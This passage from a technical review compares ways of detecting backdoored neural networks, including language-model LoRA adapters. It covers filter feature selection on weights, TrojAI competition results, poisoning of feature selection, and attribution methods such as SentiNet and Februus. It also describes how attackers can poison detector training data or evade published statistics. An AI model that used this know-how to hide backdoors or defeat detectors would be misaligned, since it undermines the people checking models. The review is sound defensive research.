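For a yes-or-no feature, diff is 1 if the two examples differ and 0 if they match. For a numeric feature, diff is the size of the difference divided by the feature's range. ReliefF, the best-known version, uses several nearest hits and misses instead of one of each, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

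Suppose the XOR example also has an irrelevant bit C, and the data contains one model for each of the eight combinations. The nearest hit of any model differs from it only in C, so C's weight falls by 1/8 each time and ends at −1. The nearest miss differs only in X₁ or only in X₂. If the algorithm breaks these ties evenly, the weights of X₁ and X₂ both end at +0.5, so Relief identifies both relevant features without testing any pairs.

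This works less well when most features are irrelevant. With two useful weights among ten million, the other weights almost entirely determine which models count as similar. Some versions therefore run the algorithm repeatedly on large feature sets. Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, compared versions of Relief on simulated genetic data, most of it with at least 100 features. All but one were good at detecting pairs of features that were informative only together. The versions best at this also used very dissimilar examples, which made them much less sensitive to features that were informative individually. According to the paper, earlier tests with 100 features showed that Relief methods can't detect groups of four or five features that carry no information in smaller combinations.

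The running time grows in proportion to the number of features and to the square of the number of examples. The quadratic growth is rarely a problem for backdoor detection, where each example is a model and few collections contain more than a few thousand.

### Rare features

A feature can identify backdoored models with certainty and still score badly because it seldom occurs. If it is present in a fraction q of cases, its mutual information with any label is at most its own entropy,

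−q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q).

For q = 0.001, this limit is about 0.011 bits. The feature reaches it only if it matches the label exactly, so 0.1% of the models must be backdoored too, and no other feature could then score higher. In a collection where half the models are backdoored, the feature can provide at most about 0.001 bits, because it determines the label for one model in a thousand and gives almost no information about the rest.

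Suppose a collection has 5,000 backdoored and 5,000 clean models. Ten of the backdoored models have an extra branch in their architecture, and no clean model does. A second feature is present in 52% of the backdoored models and 48% of the clean ones.

| Score | Extra branch | Common weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Chi-squared | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| F ratio | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
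| Distance of the AUC from 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The common feature ranks first on every score, although it is barely better than guessing. The scores correctly measure how much a feature helps on average over the whole collection, but a defender who wants to catch an unusual attack needs a feature that is decisive in a few cases.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classes events as extremely rare if they make up at most 1% of the data. It covers remedies such as duplicating rare cases or giving errors on them more weight. These remedies help when the label is rare, but they do nothing for the extra branch, because the collection already contains as many backdoored models as clean ones and only one kind of backdoor among many is rare.

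The defender could instead rank each feature by the percentage of models containing it that are backdoored, which is 100% for the extra branch. But a meaningless feature that occurs in ten models has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring only in backdoored ones, so among ten million such features, roughly ten thousand would also score 100%. The defender would need more examples to separate the extra branch from these statistically, whereas someone who knows the published architecture could recognise it immediately.

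### Ten million candidates

Common features can also match the labels by chance. With 20 models, a random yes-or-no feature has a (1/2)^20 chance of matching every label, or about one in a million, so about ten out of ten million such features would match.

Larger collections rule out perfect matches but still leave plenty of misleading ones. For a feature unrelated to the label, the measured AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

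√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of backdoored and clean models. With 100 of each, this is √(201/120,000), or about 0.04. Now suppose the defender scores ten million weights and none of them has anything to do with backdoors. On a bell curve, about one value in ten million lies more than 5.3 standard deviations from the middle. The luckiest weight should therefore deviate by about 5.3 × 0.041 ≈ 0.22, giving it an AUC of about 0.72 or 0.28.

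If a weight that a backdoor affects has an AUC of 0.65, around 2,500 irrelevant weights would deviate from 0.5 by at least as much. A filter that kept the top thousand weights would therefore probably discard the affected one.

This calculation assumes that the weights are independent, which is only an approximation because training adjusts them together. Correlated weights behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so the largest deviation expected by chance is smaller. But even if the ten million weights behaved like only 10,000 independent ones, that deviation would still be about 0.16, slightly more than the real weight's. The bell curve is also only approximate so far from the middle.

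More models help considerably. With about 210 of each kind, the largest chance deviation among the irrelevant weights is about 0.15, the same as the real weight's deviation. With 1,000 of each, it is only 0.07. The number of features matters less. With 100 models of each kind, going from ten million features to a billion raises the largest chance deviation only from 0.22 to 0.25. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest that ranking features individually may tolerate a number of irrelevant features that grows exponentially with the number of examples. Wrappers and pair searches tolerate fewer because they try many more combinations, so they are more likely to find one that looks useful by chance.

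Held-out validation means testing the selected features on models that weren't used to choose them. Weights that scored well by chance fall back to an AUC of around 0.5. If the defender had 200 new models and retested only the 2,500 or so irrelevant weights, fewer than one should reach a deviation of 0.15 again in the same direction, while the real weight would do so about half the time. But validation can't restore a useful feature that the filter has already discarded, and it uses up models. If the defender split the original 200 in half, nearly 100,000 irrelevant weights would score at least as well as the real one in the first half.

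A quicker check is to add random features and see where they rank. Guyon and Elisseeff call these probes, and recommend dropping any feature that ranks no higher than a probe. Letteri, Di Cecco and Della Penna (2020), in *Dataset Optimization Strategies for Malware Traffic Detection*, added three random features to the 33 in a dataset of network traffic. mRMR ranked them 29th, 35th and 36th of 36, but joint mutual information, which can in principle detect combinations of features, ranked them 19th, 2nd and 3rd. Joint mutual information may have ranked the random features higher because it requires estimating more probabilities from the same data, which leaves more room for error.

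### When an attacker supplies some of the data

Feature selection also assumes that the examples are trustworthy. An attacker who can add examples to the collection can change which features the algorithm selects, either to make the detector less accurate or to make it rely on features that are easy to manipulate later. A defender who trains every model in the collection is much less exposed to this attack than one who gathers examples from outside.

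Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure, and each training set began with 300 files. To measure the damage, the team compared the k highest-ranked features before and after poisoning, using

(r·d − k²) / (k·(d − k))

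where d is the total number of features and r is the number the two selections have in common. The result is 1 for identical selections and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. With k = 30 and d = 114, chance gives an overlap of about 8 features.

With less than 5% of the training data poisoned, the features LASSO selected overlapped with its original selection little more than a random selection would. With 20% poisoned, its classification error rose from 2% to 20%. Randomly copying examples and reversing their labels did much less harm. Ridge regression was somewhat less affected, which Xiao and colleagues suggest is because it spreads its weights over more features. The rise in error is stronger evidence of harm than the changed selection, because different subsets can work equally well when features carry overlapping information.

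Filters are also vulnerable to data poisoning. Liu and Ditzler designed poisoned data for filters based on mutual information, and found on 16 datasets that data designed to poison one filter could also affect others. Gupta, Golota and Ditzler found on five datasets that poisoning made the features selected by such filters, including mRMR, much less stable.

How much an attacker needs to know about the training data is less clear. In the PDF experiments, poison designed using a separate sample of similar files worked about as well as poison designed using the real training set. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that for LASSO, seeing the training data can give an attacker a large advantage. The proof again relies on there being many candidate features. In any particular dataset, a few irrelevant features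 happen to be close to being selected, and the more features there are, the more likely it is that at least one needs only a little poison to be selected. An attacker who can see the data can look for that feature, while one who knows only the general distribution has to guess.

Deng and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 300 examples and 500,000 features. The PDF result may differ because it involved far fewer features, and a second sample is a better guide to which of 114 keywords are vulnerable than to which of 500,000 noisy measurements are. If so, keeping the training data secret would help most when a defender scores individual weights.

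An expert who chooses features without looking at the data avoids this risk, but poisoned examples could still distort the detector trained on those features.

### Choosing features that are hard to manipulate

Even with honest training data, selection can make a detector easier to evade, because an attacker has fewer features to change. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, therefore choose the set of features θ that maximises

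G(θ) + λ·S(θ)

where G is the detector's accuracy when nobody is trying to evade it. S is the average number of changes an attacker would need to make to a malicious example before the detector accepted it, and λ sets how much this counts.

Zhang and colleagues used this score in a wrapper and compared it with ordinary wrappers. On spam, their method detected significantly more of the manipulated messages at a false positive rate of 1%, with no significant loss on unmanipulated ones. On malicious PDF files, their method did better in most cases, but the results varied more, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector completely.

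They also tested whether the evenness of a detector's weights could stand in for S, which takes much longer to calculate. Across 200 linear classifiers, the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that evenly spread weights aren't a general sign of security, though it doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues' explanation for ridge regression, which concerns poisoned training data.

Calculating S takes a lot of computation because the defender has to simulate attacks on every detector the wrapper trains. *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks* adapts a filter instead, because the wrapper takes too long on large datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple filter rule for PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can't easily remove them without breaking the file. Keywords that are common in malicious files and rare in legitimate ones are therefore safer evidence than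 keywords common in legitimate files, which an attacker could just add.

Both the wrapper and this rule depend on an assumption about which changes are easy for an attacker. For backdoored models, a defender would similarly need to know which weights or statistics an attacker can alter without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy on clean inputs. Labelled examples of past attacks don't show this directly, so an expert has to supply it even when an algorithm chooses the final features.

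## How filter selection compares with expert-specified features

An expert might expect a backdoored model to have unusually large weights, because a small trigger has to cause a large change in the output. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested this idea on ResNet image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. They calculated the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of each weight tensor, or block of weights in the network, and averaged the norms over the whole model. The averages for clean and backdoored models were so similar that a detector using them was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

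The norms did contain some information, though. A random forest given the norm of every tensor separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. This may be because a backdoor raises some norms and lowers others, which an average would hide. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why these features should work. They got much better results by treating every weight as a possible feature and using a filter to choose among them.

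### Picking 1,000 weights out of millions

The defender needs a collection of models with the same architecture, each labelled clean or backdoored. The main version of the method has five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, usually the public pretrained model that all the others started from.
2. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights.
3. Train a separate detector on each tensor, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC.
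4. Score each weight in those tensors by how far its AUC is from 0.5, and keep the top 1,000.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights.

Logistic regression gives the probability that a model is backdoored as

1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x holds the 1,000 selected weights, and w and b are learned. A higher value of any one feature can only push this probability in one direction. The filter therefore looks for weights that tend to be higher in backdoored models, or that tend to be lower. It would miss a weight that a backdoor sometimes raises and sometimes lowers.

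Subtracting the pretrained weights from every model doesn't affect whether a linear function can separate the models, but it makes the second step, dividing by the standard deviation, more useful. Suppose the pretrained weights in a tensor have a standard deviation of 1 and fine-tuning changes them by about 0.01. If one model was fine-tuned for longer and its changes are twice as large, dividing the full weights by their standard deviation hardly corrects for this. After subtraction, the tensor contains only the changes, so the division puts both models on the same scale.

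The third step stops large tensors from crowding out small ones. A normalisation layer might have 64 informative weights, while a word-embedding table has 20 million weights. Even if none of those 20 million were informative, enough of them would score well by chance to fill most of the 1,000 places.

These steps helped more on TrojAI's question-answering models than on the image classifiers. Without the reference model, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on the question-answering models and from 0.99 to 0.97 on the image classifiers. Without tensor selection, it fell to 0.91 and 0.98, respectively.

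Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 training models, which is surprisingly few. With 25 clean and 25 backdoored models and ten million irrelevant, independent weights, about a thousand weights would have an AUC above 0.82 or below 0.18 by chance. A weight that a backdoor affects would need a more extreme AUC to be sure of being selected. The method's success suggests that backdoors shift many weights quite consistently, or that the weights are so strongly correlated that far fewer are effectively independent.

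### Results by round

The table compares this method's AUC with those of ICSI's detector and the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues list from TrojAI's public leaderboard. ICSI's detector feeds expert-chosen weight statistics to tree-based classifiers.

| Round | Task | Filter on single weights | ICSI's weight statistics | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection, first | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
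| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection, second | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents, first | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents, second | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The filter matched or beat the best other entry in three of the six rounds. It used the same procedure in every round, while the competing teams generally adapted their detectors to each one.

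In round 13 it failed, with a cross-entropy of 1.14, much worse than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time. Huster and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and test models, including their triggers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a varied dataset in *object-detection-feb2023*. Some models detected made-up traffic signs in street scenes, and others detected objects in aerial photographs. A trigger could change an object's class, delete the box around it, move the box or add a new one. Some triggers worked only if they had the right colour, texture, shape or position.

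A change in the triggers seems a more likely explanation than a lack of training data. There were only about 40 models for each architecture, but round 15 had just as few, and the filter reached 0.97 there. A weight selected because it responds to one kind of backdoor may be useless for detecting another. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 in round 13 used a form of trigger inversion, which searches each suspect model directly and so depends less on what earlier backdoors looked like.

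### Were the methods tested on the same models?

In round 13, ICSI scored 0.75 with expert-specified features, and the filter scored 0.52. This gap may not mean that expert-specified features are better, because the two scores may come from different models. The filter's score comes from the leaderboard, for which NIST ran each detector on 192 hidden models. Reese and colleagues don't state which models ICSI used.

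Two details suggest that ICSI's figures may not be leaderboard results from the same period. ICSI's detector ran for 34.3 hours in round 13, but the test server allowed ten minutes per model, or 32 hours for all 192. ICSI reports a cross-entropy of 0.09 for round 15, but the lowest that Huster and colleagues list for any entry is 0.25. ICSI may have submitted its detector later, or tested it on another set of models. Comparing 0.52 with 0.93 is safer because both are leaderboard scores.

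The leaderboard's main table shows only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, so a team that submits often has more chances to get a good result. NIST also warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate how good a detector is in general.

The image-recognition round offers a fairer comparison between a filter and expert-specified features. A team from SRI International submitted a detector that used histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues, with 100 bins per histogram. Its leaderboard AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.99 for the filter. The detector ignored the order of the layers so that it could work on unfamiliar architectures. The team suspects that this hurt its performance, so the histograms may not be the only reason for its low score.

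### Why sorting the weights helps some models and hurts others

A filter on single weights relies on a given weight, such as number 5,000, doing roughly the same job in every model. This is plausible if all the models began as copies of one pretrained network. But if each started from different random weights, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the neuron that detects a curve might be third in one model and fortieth in another.

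Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. Suppose a backdoor creates one unusually large weight, 0.9, and two backdoored models contain the tensors

(0.1, 0.9, −0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.9).

The large weight is second in one model and fourth in the other, so neither position is a reliable feature. After sorting, both tensors become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9), and the large weight is always last. But sorting discards information about which neurons each weight connects.

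The team tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose backdoors were designed to evade detection. All the models started from random weights.

| Task | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

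These results show that a filter can find backdoors that someone has tried to hide, at least when it has labelled examples made in the same way. They also weaken the contrast between filter selection and expert-specified features. The first, middle and last entries of a sorted tensor are its minimum, median and maximum, the same three statistics that ICSI's experts chose. The filter chooses from thousands of similar statistics, but only because an expert realised that the order of the neurons was arbitrary.

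For fine-tuned models, sorting can throw away useful information. In round 15, it lowered the leaderboard AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. In the image-recognition round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers in the results for separate architectures, but the leaderboard AUC was 0.99 with or without sorting. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

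Random starting weights aren't always a problem for the unsorted method. TrojAI's game-playing agents started from random weights, yet the unsorted method had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89 on them, and sorting didn't improve either score. A defender with labelled models can compare both versions on held-out models.

Sorting also helped when the trigger changed. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers on pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard trigger for some of the backdoored ones and a watermark for the rest. They trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. Across the four combinations of trigger and network design, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. A filter can therefore detect an unfamiliar trigger in some cases, although these two were much simpler than the triggers in round 13.

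### Histograms or features learned from raw weights?

SRI compared hand-designed features with learned ones for detecting backdoors in models that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless. The detector that used hand-designed histogram features had an AUC of 0.67. A neural network that learned its own features from the raw weights, without a filter to select them, reached 0.80.

To cope with the arbitrary order of neurons, SRI designed the network so that reordering them could not affect its answer. This restriction also reduces how much it has to learn. Take a function of three numbers that includes single terms and products of two. Without the restriction, it has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers and nine for their products. If the order must not matter, the function has to take the form

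a + b·Σx_i + c·Σx_i² + d·(Σx_i)²

which has only four coefficients, however many numbers there are. SRI's network applies the same principle to the rows and columns of weight matrices.

This approach needs a lot of memory for large networks. SRI reports that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on its graphics processor. It therefore tested the method only on the PDF classifiers, which have a few small layers.

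The result doesn't show that learned features are generally better than expert-specified ones. ICSI reports an AUC of 0.99 for its weight statistics in the first malware round, which used the PDF classifiers. If the test models were comparable, ICSI's hand-designed features did much better than the learned ones, while another team's did worse. The neural network may also have had too little training data, since NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) lists only 120 training models for the round, half of them backdoored.

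### When larger norms do reveal a backdoor

The idea that backdoored models have larger norms failed on TrojAI's image classifiers but worked well on LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that store the changes made by fine-tuning a language model. For each weight matrix it changes, the adapter holds two thin matrices, A and B, whose product ΔW = BA is added to the original weights.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 19 expert-designed features on 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones. The average norm of the weight changes had an AUC of 0.983, and the standard deviation of the norms across each adapter's 196 modules separated the two groups perfectly. Features that measured concentration in a few dominant directions, another plausible sign of a backdoor, had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64.

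One likely reason norms worked here is that an adapter contains only the changes from the base model. In a complete network, the pretrained weights account for most of the norm and can hide a small increase. If that is the reason, the expert's intuition was reasonable, but the expert should have measured the norms after subtracting a reference model.

Four clean adapters are too few to estimate a false positive rate. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of about 1%. The threshold is the highest clean value, so a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. All the adapters also had the same base model, task and size.

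Features that work on one set of adapters may fail on another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes earlier detectors that reached an AUC of 1.00 using measures of the main directions in ΔW. One of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a drop in AUC from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

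Khilar's own method uses an expert-specified feature that needs no backdoored examples. It measures how strongly the changes in a language model's early layers act on each token, which is a word or part of a word. It then compares each score with the token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and reports the token that stands out most. This comparison is needed because the raw rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. With it, the top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is strong evidence that a good expert-specified feature can work without a large labelled collection. But Khilar also shows that attackers who know the statistic can defeat it, and most of the models had fewer than half a billion parameters.

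Other expert intuitions have worked only for some attacks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for signs that a backdoor has created a shortcut through a network's early layers, but it found no clear indication of a backdoor in the weights for one of the attacks it tested.

### Selecting features to detect malware and intruders

Malware detection is a useful comparison because people who write malware also try to hide what it does. The field has much larger datasets than backdoor detection, and its features often have names that experts can interpret.

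Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *A Study on the Importance of Features in Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats*, studied long-running, targeted intrusions, many of them by state-backed groups. They used 2,086 programs from 15 such groups and 9,021 other malicious programs, with several thousand features per program. They used seven selection methods to choose 110 features each, then tested each set with three kinds of classifier. The two filters, ReliefF and spectral feature selection, had the lowest average accuracy. On the F1 score, which is a fairer measure when one class is much larger than the other, ReliefF did better than one of the other methods.

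All seven methods chose the same nine features. If each had chosen 110 features at random from about 4,000, the chance of all seven sharing even one would be negligible. Several of the nine make sense to a security expert, such as the use of Windows libraries for networking and for changing security settings. Another was the minor version number of the linker, a tool used to build the program. This number may reflect a group's software tools more than what its programs do, so it could help identify a known group but might be useless once the group updates its tools.

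The study compares selection algorithms only with one another, not with an expert-chosen feature set, so its results are better evidence about which filters to use than about whether to use an expert. The classifiers also had to tell targeted intrusions from other malware, not from harmless programs.

### Asking a language model to choose

In *LLM-FS*, Gill, Haneef K and Madhu Kumar (2026) asked language models to score features for malware detection. This is closer to a test of expert knowledge, because a language model may have learned in training that, for example, unusually random-looking data can be a sign of compressed or encrypted malicious code. The dataset contained 934,000 files with 2,381 features each. Each selection method kept 341 features, and the team trained several classifiers on them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of these classifiers.

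| Selection method | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees (embedded method) | 95.4 | 96.5 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared filter | 94.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| ANOVA filter | 94.2 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
| Random selection | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Mutual information filter | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.2 | 91.9 | 92.5 |

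GPT-4o nearly matched the best method with the random forest, but did worse than the chi-squared and ANOVA filters with the other two classifiers. Choosing features at random worked almost as well as most of the methods and better than mutual information. Many of the features probably carry overlapping information, so almost any 341 of them are enough to classify most files, which makes the dataset a weak test of feature selection.

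GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than random selection, and their results are identical for every classifier, probably because they selected the same features. The method gives a feature a neutral score of 0.5 if the language model doesn't return a valid number. If this happened for most features, both models would have ended up with the same default selection. However, Gill and colleagues report that this fallback rule had little effect in practice, so the cause remains unclear.

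The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4o's prior knowledge. Gill and colleagues describe the method as using only feature names and a description of the task, but their algorithm also puts statistics into each prompt, including the feature's average and standard deviation in malicious and harmless files and the difference between the two averages. GPT-4o could have ranked the features largely by that difference, much as an ANOVA filter would. Testing GPT-4o with names alone and with statistics alone would show how much each contributes.

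Tsafrir and colleagues made a more direct comparison for malicious MP4 video files. They tested two ways of extracting features from a file's structure alongside one that used expert knowledge, according to *Enhancing Efficiency and Privacy in Memory-Based Malware Classification through Feature Selection* (Sazzed and Ullah, 2023).

Sazzed and Ullah combined the two approaches by using filters to narrow down 56 features that other researchers had designed to reveal hidden malware in a computer's memory. A random forest performed at least as well with 14 or 28 of the features as with all 56. Filtering was easier here than it would be with millions of raw weights, because experts had already limited the candidates to measurements likely to matter.

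### Choosing between the approaches

The choice between filter selection and expert-specified features depends mainly on how closely the defender's labelled examples resemble the suspect model. A filter on single weights is better when the defender has at least about 50 labelled models with the same architecture and similar training and backdoors. In the image-recognition round, it picked up evidence that the average norm and SRI's histograms largely missed. It also doesn't require a theory of how backdoors affect weights, which helps because several reasonable theories have turned out to be wrong.

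Expert-specified features are more useful when labelled backdoored models are scarce or the attack may be new. Khilar needed only clean models for comparison, and the row-sum test can be run on a single model. An expert can also check for a rare sign that a filter would discard, such as an extra branch in the architecture. But if the expert's theory is wrong for a particular attack, collecting more models won't fix it.

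Neither approach is always better against deliberately hidden backdoors. The filter worked on the evasive backdoors from the 2022 competition because it could be trained on labelled examples of them. Without such examples, it can't identify which weights the attacker has changed. An expert-specified feature can still work if it measures something the attacker can't easily avoid changing, but attackers can learn what to hide if the feature is published.

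There is a good case for combining the approaches, and the most successful weight-based detectors already do so to some extent. Experts decide how to align the models and which measurements to consider, and an algorithm chooses which of those measurements to use. A defender could go further and let the algorithm choose from both ICSI's statistics and the sorted weights, while always keeping a few expert-chosen checks for rare attacks.

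Another option is to combine weight features with a search for triggers. SRI calculated its histograms from gradients on inputs with candidate triggers. These gradients measure how a model's output responds to changes in its weights. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on the image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the PDF classifiers, but it was only 0.51 in round 13. SRI suggests that the inputs may not have activated the real triggers, or that the triggers were too varied to produce a consistent pattern.

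Testing a detector on a random sample of held-out models can overstate how well it works, whichever features it uses. Reese and colleagues took detectors built for each of three image rounds and tested them on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. A defender can estimate how well a detector will work against a new attack by excluding every model with a particular kind of trigger from feature selection and training, then testing the detector on those models.

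## Feature attribution as a way to find hidden behaviour

A detector that scores a whole model can flag it as suspicious without identifying the hidden behaviour. Feature attribution scores how much each part of a single input, such as each pixel, contributed to the model's output. If a sticker causes a backdoored classifier to label a stop sign "speed limit", the sticker's pixels should get the highest scores, and a person could see from a map of the scores what the model was responding to.

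### Four ways to calculate an attribution

Let f(x) be the model's score for one class and x_i one part of the input x. All of these methods except the first also need a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of content, such as a black or grey image.

- The **gradient** is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the score changes when x_i changes slightly. It takes little computation, but it can be close to zero for an important pixel if the score has already levelled off.
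- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the distance travelled: (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.
- **Occlusion** replaces one part of the input with the baseline and measures the drop in the score: f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by x′_i).
- The **Shapley value** is the average effect of adding part i over every order in which the n parts could be added: Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]. The sum runs over all sets S of the other parts, and f(S) is the score when only the parts in S have their real values.

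An image cut into just 20 regions has about a million such sets, so in practice software estimates Shapley values from a random sample.

### Attribution needs the trigger to be present

Suppose the score for the target class contains the term

M·max(0, t₁ + t₂ − 1.5)

where t₁ and t₂ are 1 if the two halves of a trigger are present and 0 if they are absent. With M = 20 and a baseline of (0, 0), the four methods give each half the following attributions:

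| Input (t₁, t₂) | Added to the score | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

When the whole trigger is present, every method highlights both halves, but the scores differ because the methods measure different things. Averaging the gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each half a score of 5, because the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 20 for the last quarter. Occlusion gives each half the full 10, because removing either one switches the whole term off.

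On a clean input, every attribution is exactly zero, however large M is. Adding half of the trigger to the input changes nothing. Local attribution can therefore locate a trigger that is in the input, but it gives no information about one that is absent. Trigger inversion can do better because it moves away from the clean input, but it would also have no gradient to follow if it started from (0, 0).

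### Finding the trigger in a suspicious image

A defender who checks inputs as they arrive doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, since an attack has to include it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses attribution to find the part of an image that a classifier relied on, then tests whether that part behaves like a trigger.

They use Grad-CAM, a method that scores regions instead of single pixels. A late layer of an image classifier produces many small grids of activations A^k, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight α_k, then combines the grids into a heat map:

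max(0, Σ_k α_k·A^k).

SentiNet then proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps the region where the heat map exceeds 15% of its maximum.
2. It makes heat maps for two other classes that the image might contain, and subtracts them to produce narrower versions of the region. In a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, this helps to separate the trigger from the face.
3. It pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the suspicious class.
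4. It pastes random noise in the same shape onto the same images and records the model's confidence.

The noise is a control, because a large piece of any photograph can change a model's answers when pasted over the objects in another image. If the original region changes the model's answers but noise of the same shape leaves the model confident, the content of the region is responsible. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

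On a face-recognition model with a square trigger, SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks and flagged one of 400 clean images. It did worse on the road-sign network from *BadNets*, where it detected 114 of 134 attacks and flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heat maps, which probably included parts of the sign along with the trigger.

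SentiNet also detected 333 of 338 attacks in which an adversarial patch made a clean model classify images as toasters. An alarm is therefore evidence that the input was attacked, but it doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. The method adds an estimated 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspicious region instead of testing it. It uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential part of every image and cuts it out. A second neural network fills the hole with plausible content, and the classifier labels the repaired image. Cutting out the region without filling the hole reduced accuracy by up to 10%. The second network learns from unlabelled images, which are easy to collect.

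The table gives percentages before and after adding Februus to four backdoored models.

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| German road signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| Belgian road signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.00 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

The system raises no alarm, so its owner wouldn't learn of an attack. The owner could compare the model's answers before and after the repair and treat a change as a warning. On the German road signs, however, this would cause false alarms on at least 1.6% of clean images, because accuracy fell by that much.

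Februus was weaker against a backdoor that worked only on photographs of certain people, reducing the attack success rate from 98% to 15%, perhaps because the model's prediction depended on the face as well as the trigger. Both systems also depend on the trigger occupying one part of the image, so there is no region to cut out when the trigger is a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture.

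### Why clean inputs can sometimes be enough

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how SRI International's team in TrojAI used attribution to detect backdoored game-playing agents without showing them a trigger. Such an agent receives an observation of the game, scores each possible action and estimates how good its situation is. The detector calculates the gradient of each of these outputs with respect to each part of the observation, which gives a table of gradients called a Jacobian.

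Reese and colleagues collect Jacobians over many ordinary game states and add a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. A neural network trained on agents whose status was known then classifies the agent as clean or backdoored. The paper reports an AUC of 0.99 on agents trained to avoid lava in a simple game, and 0.98 without retuning in a new, randomised version.

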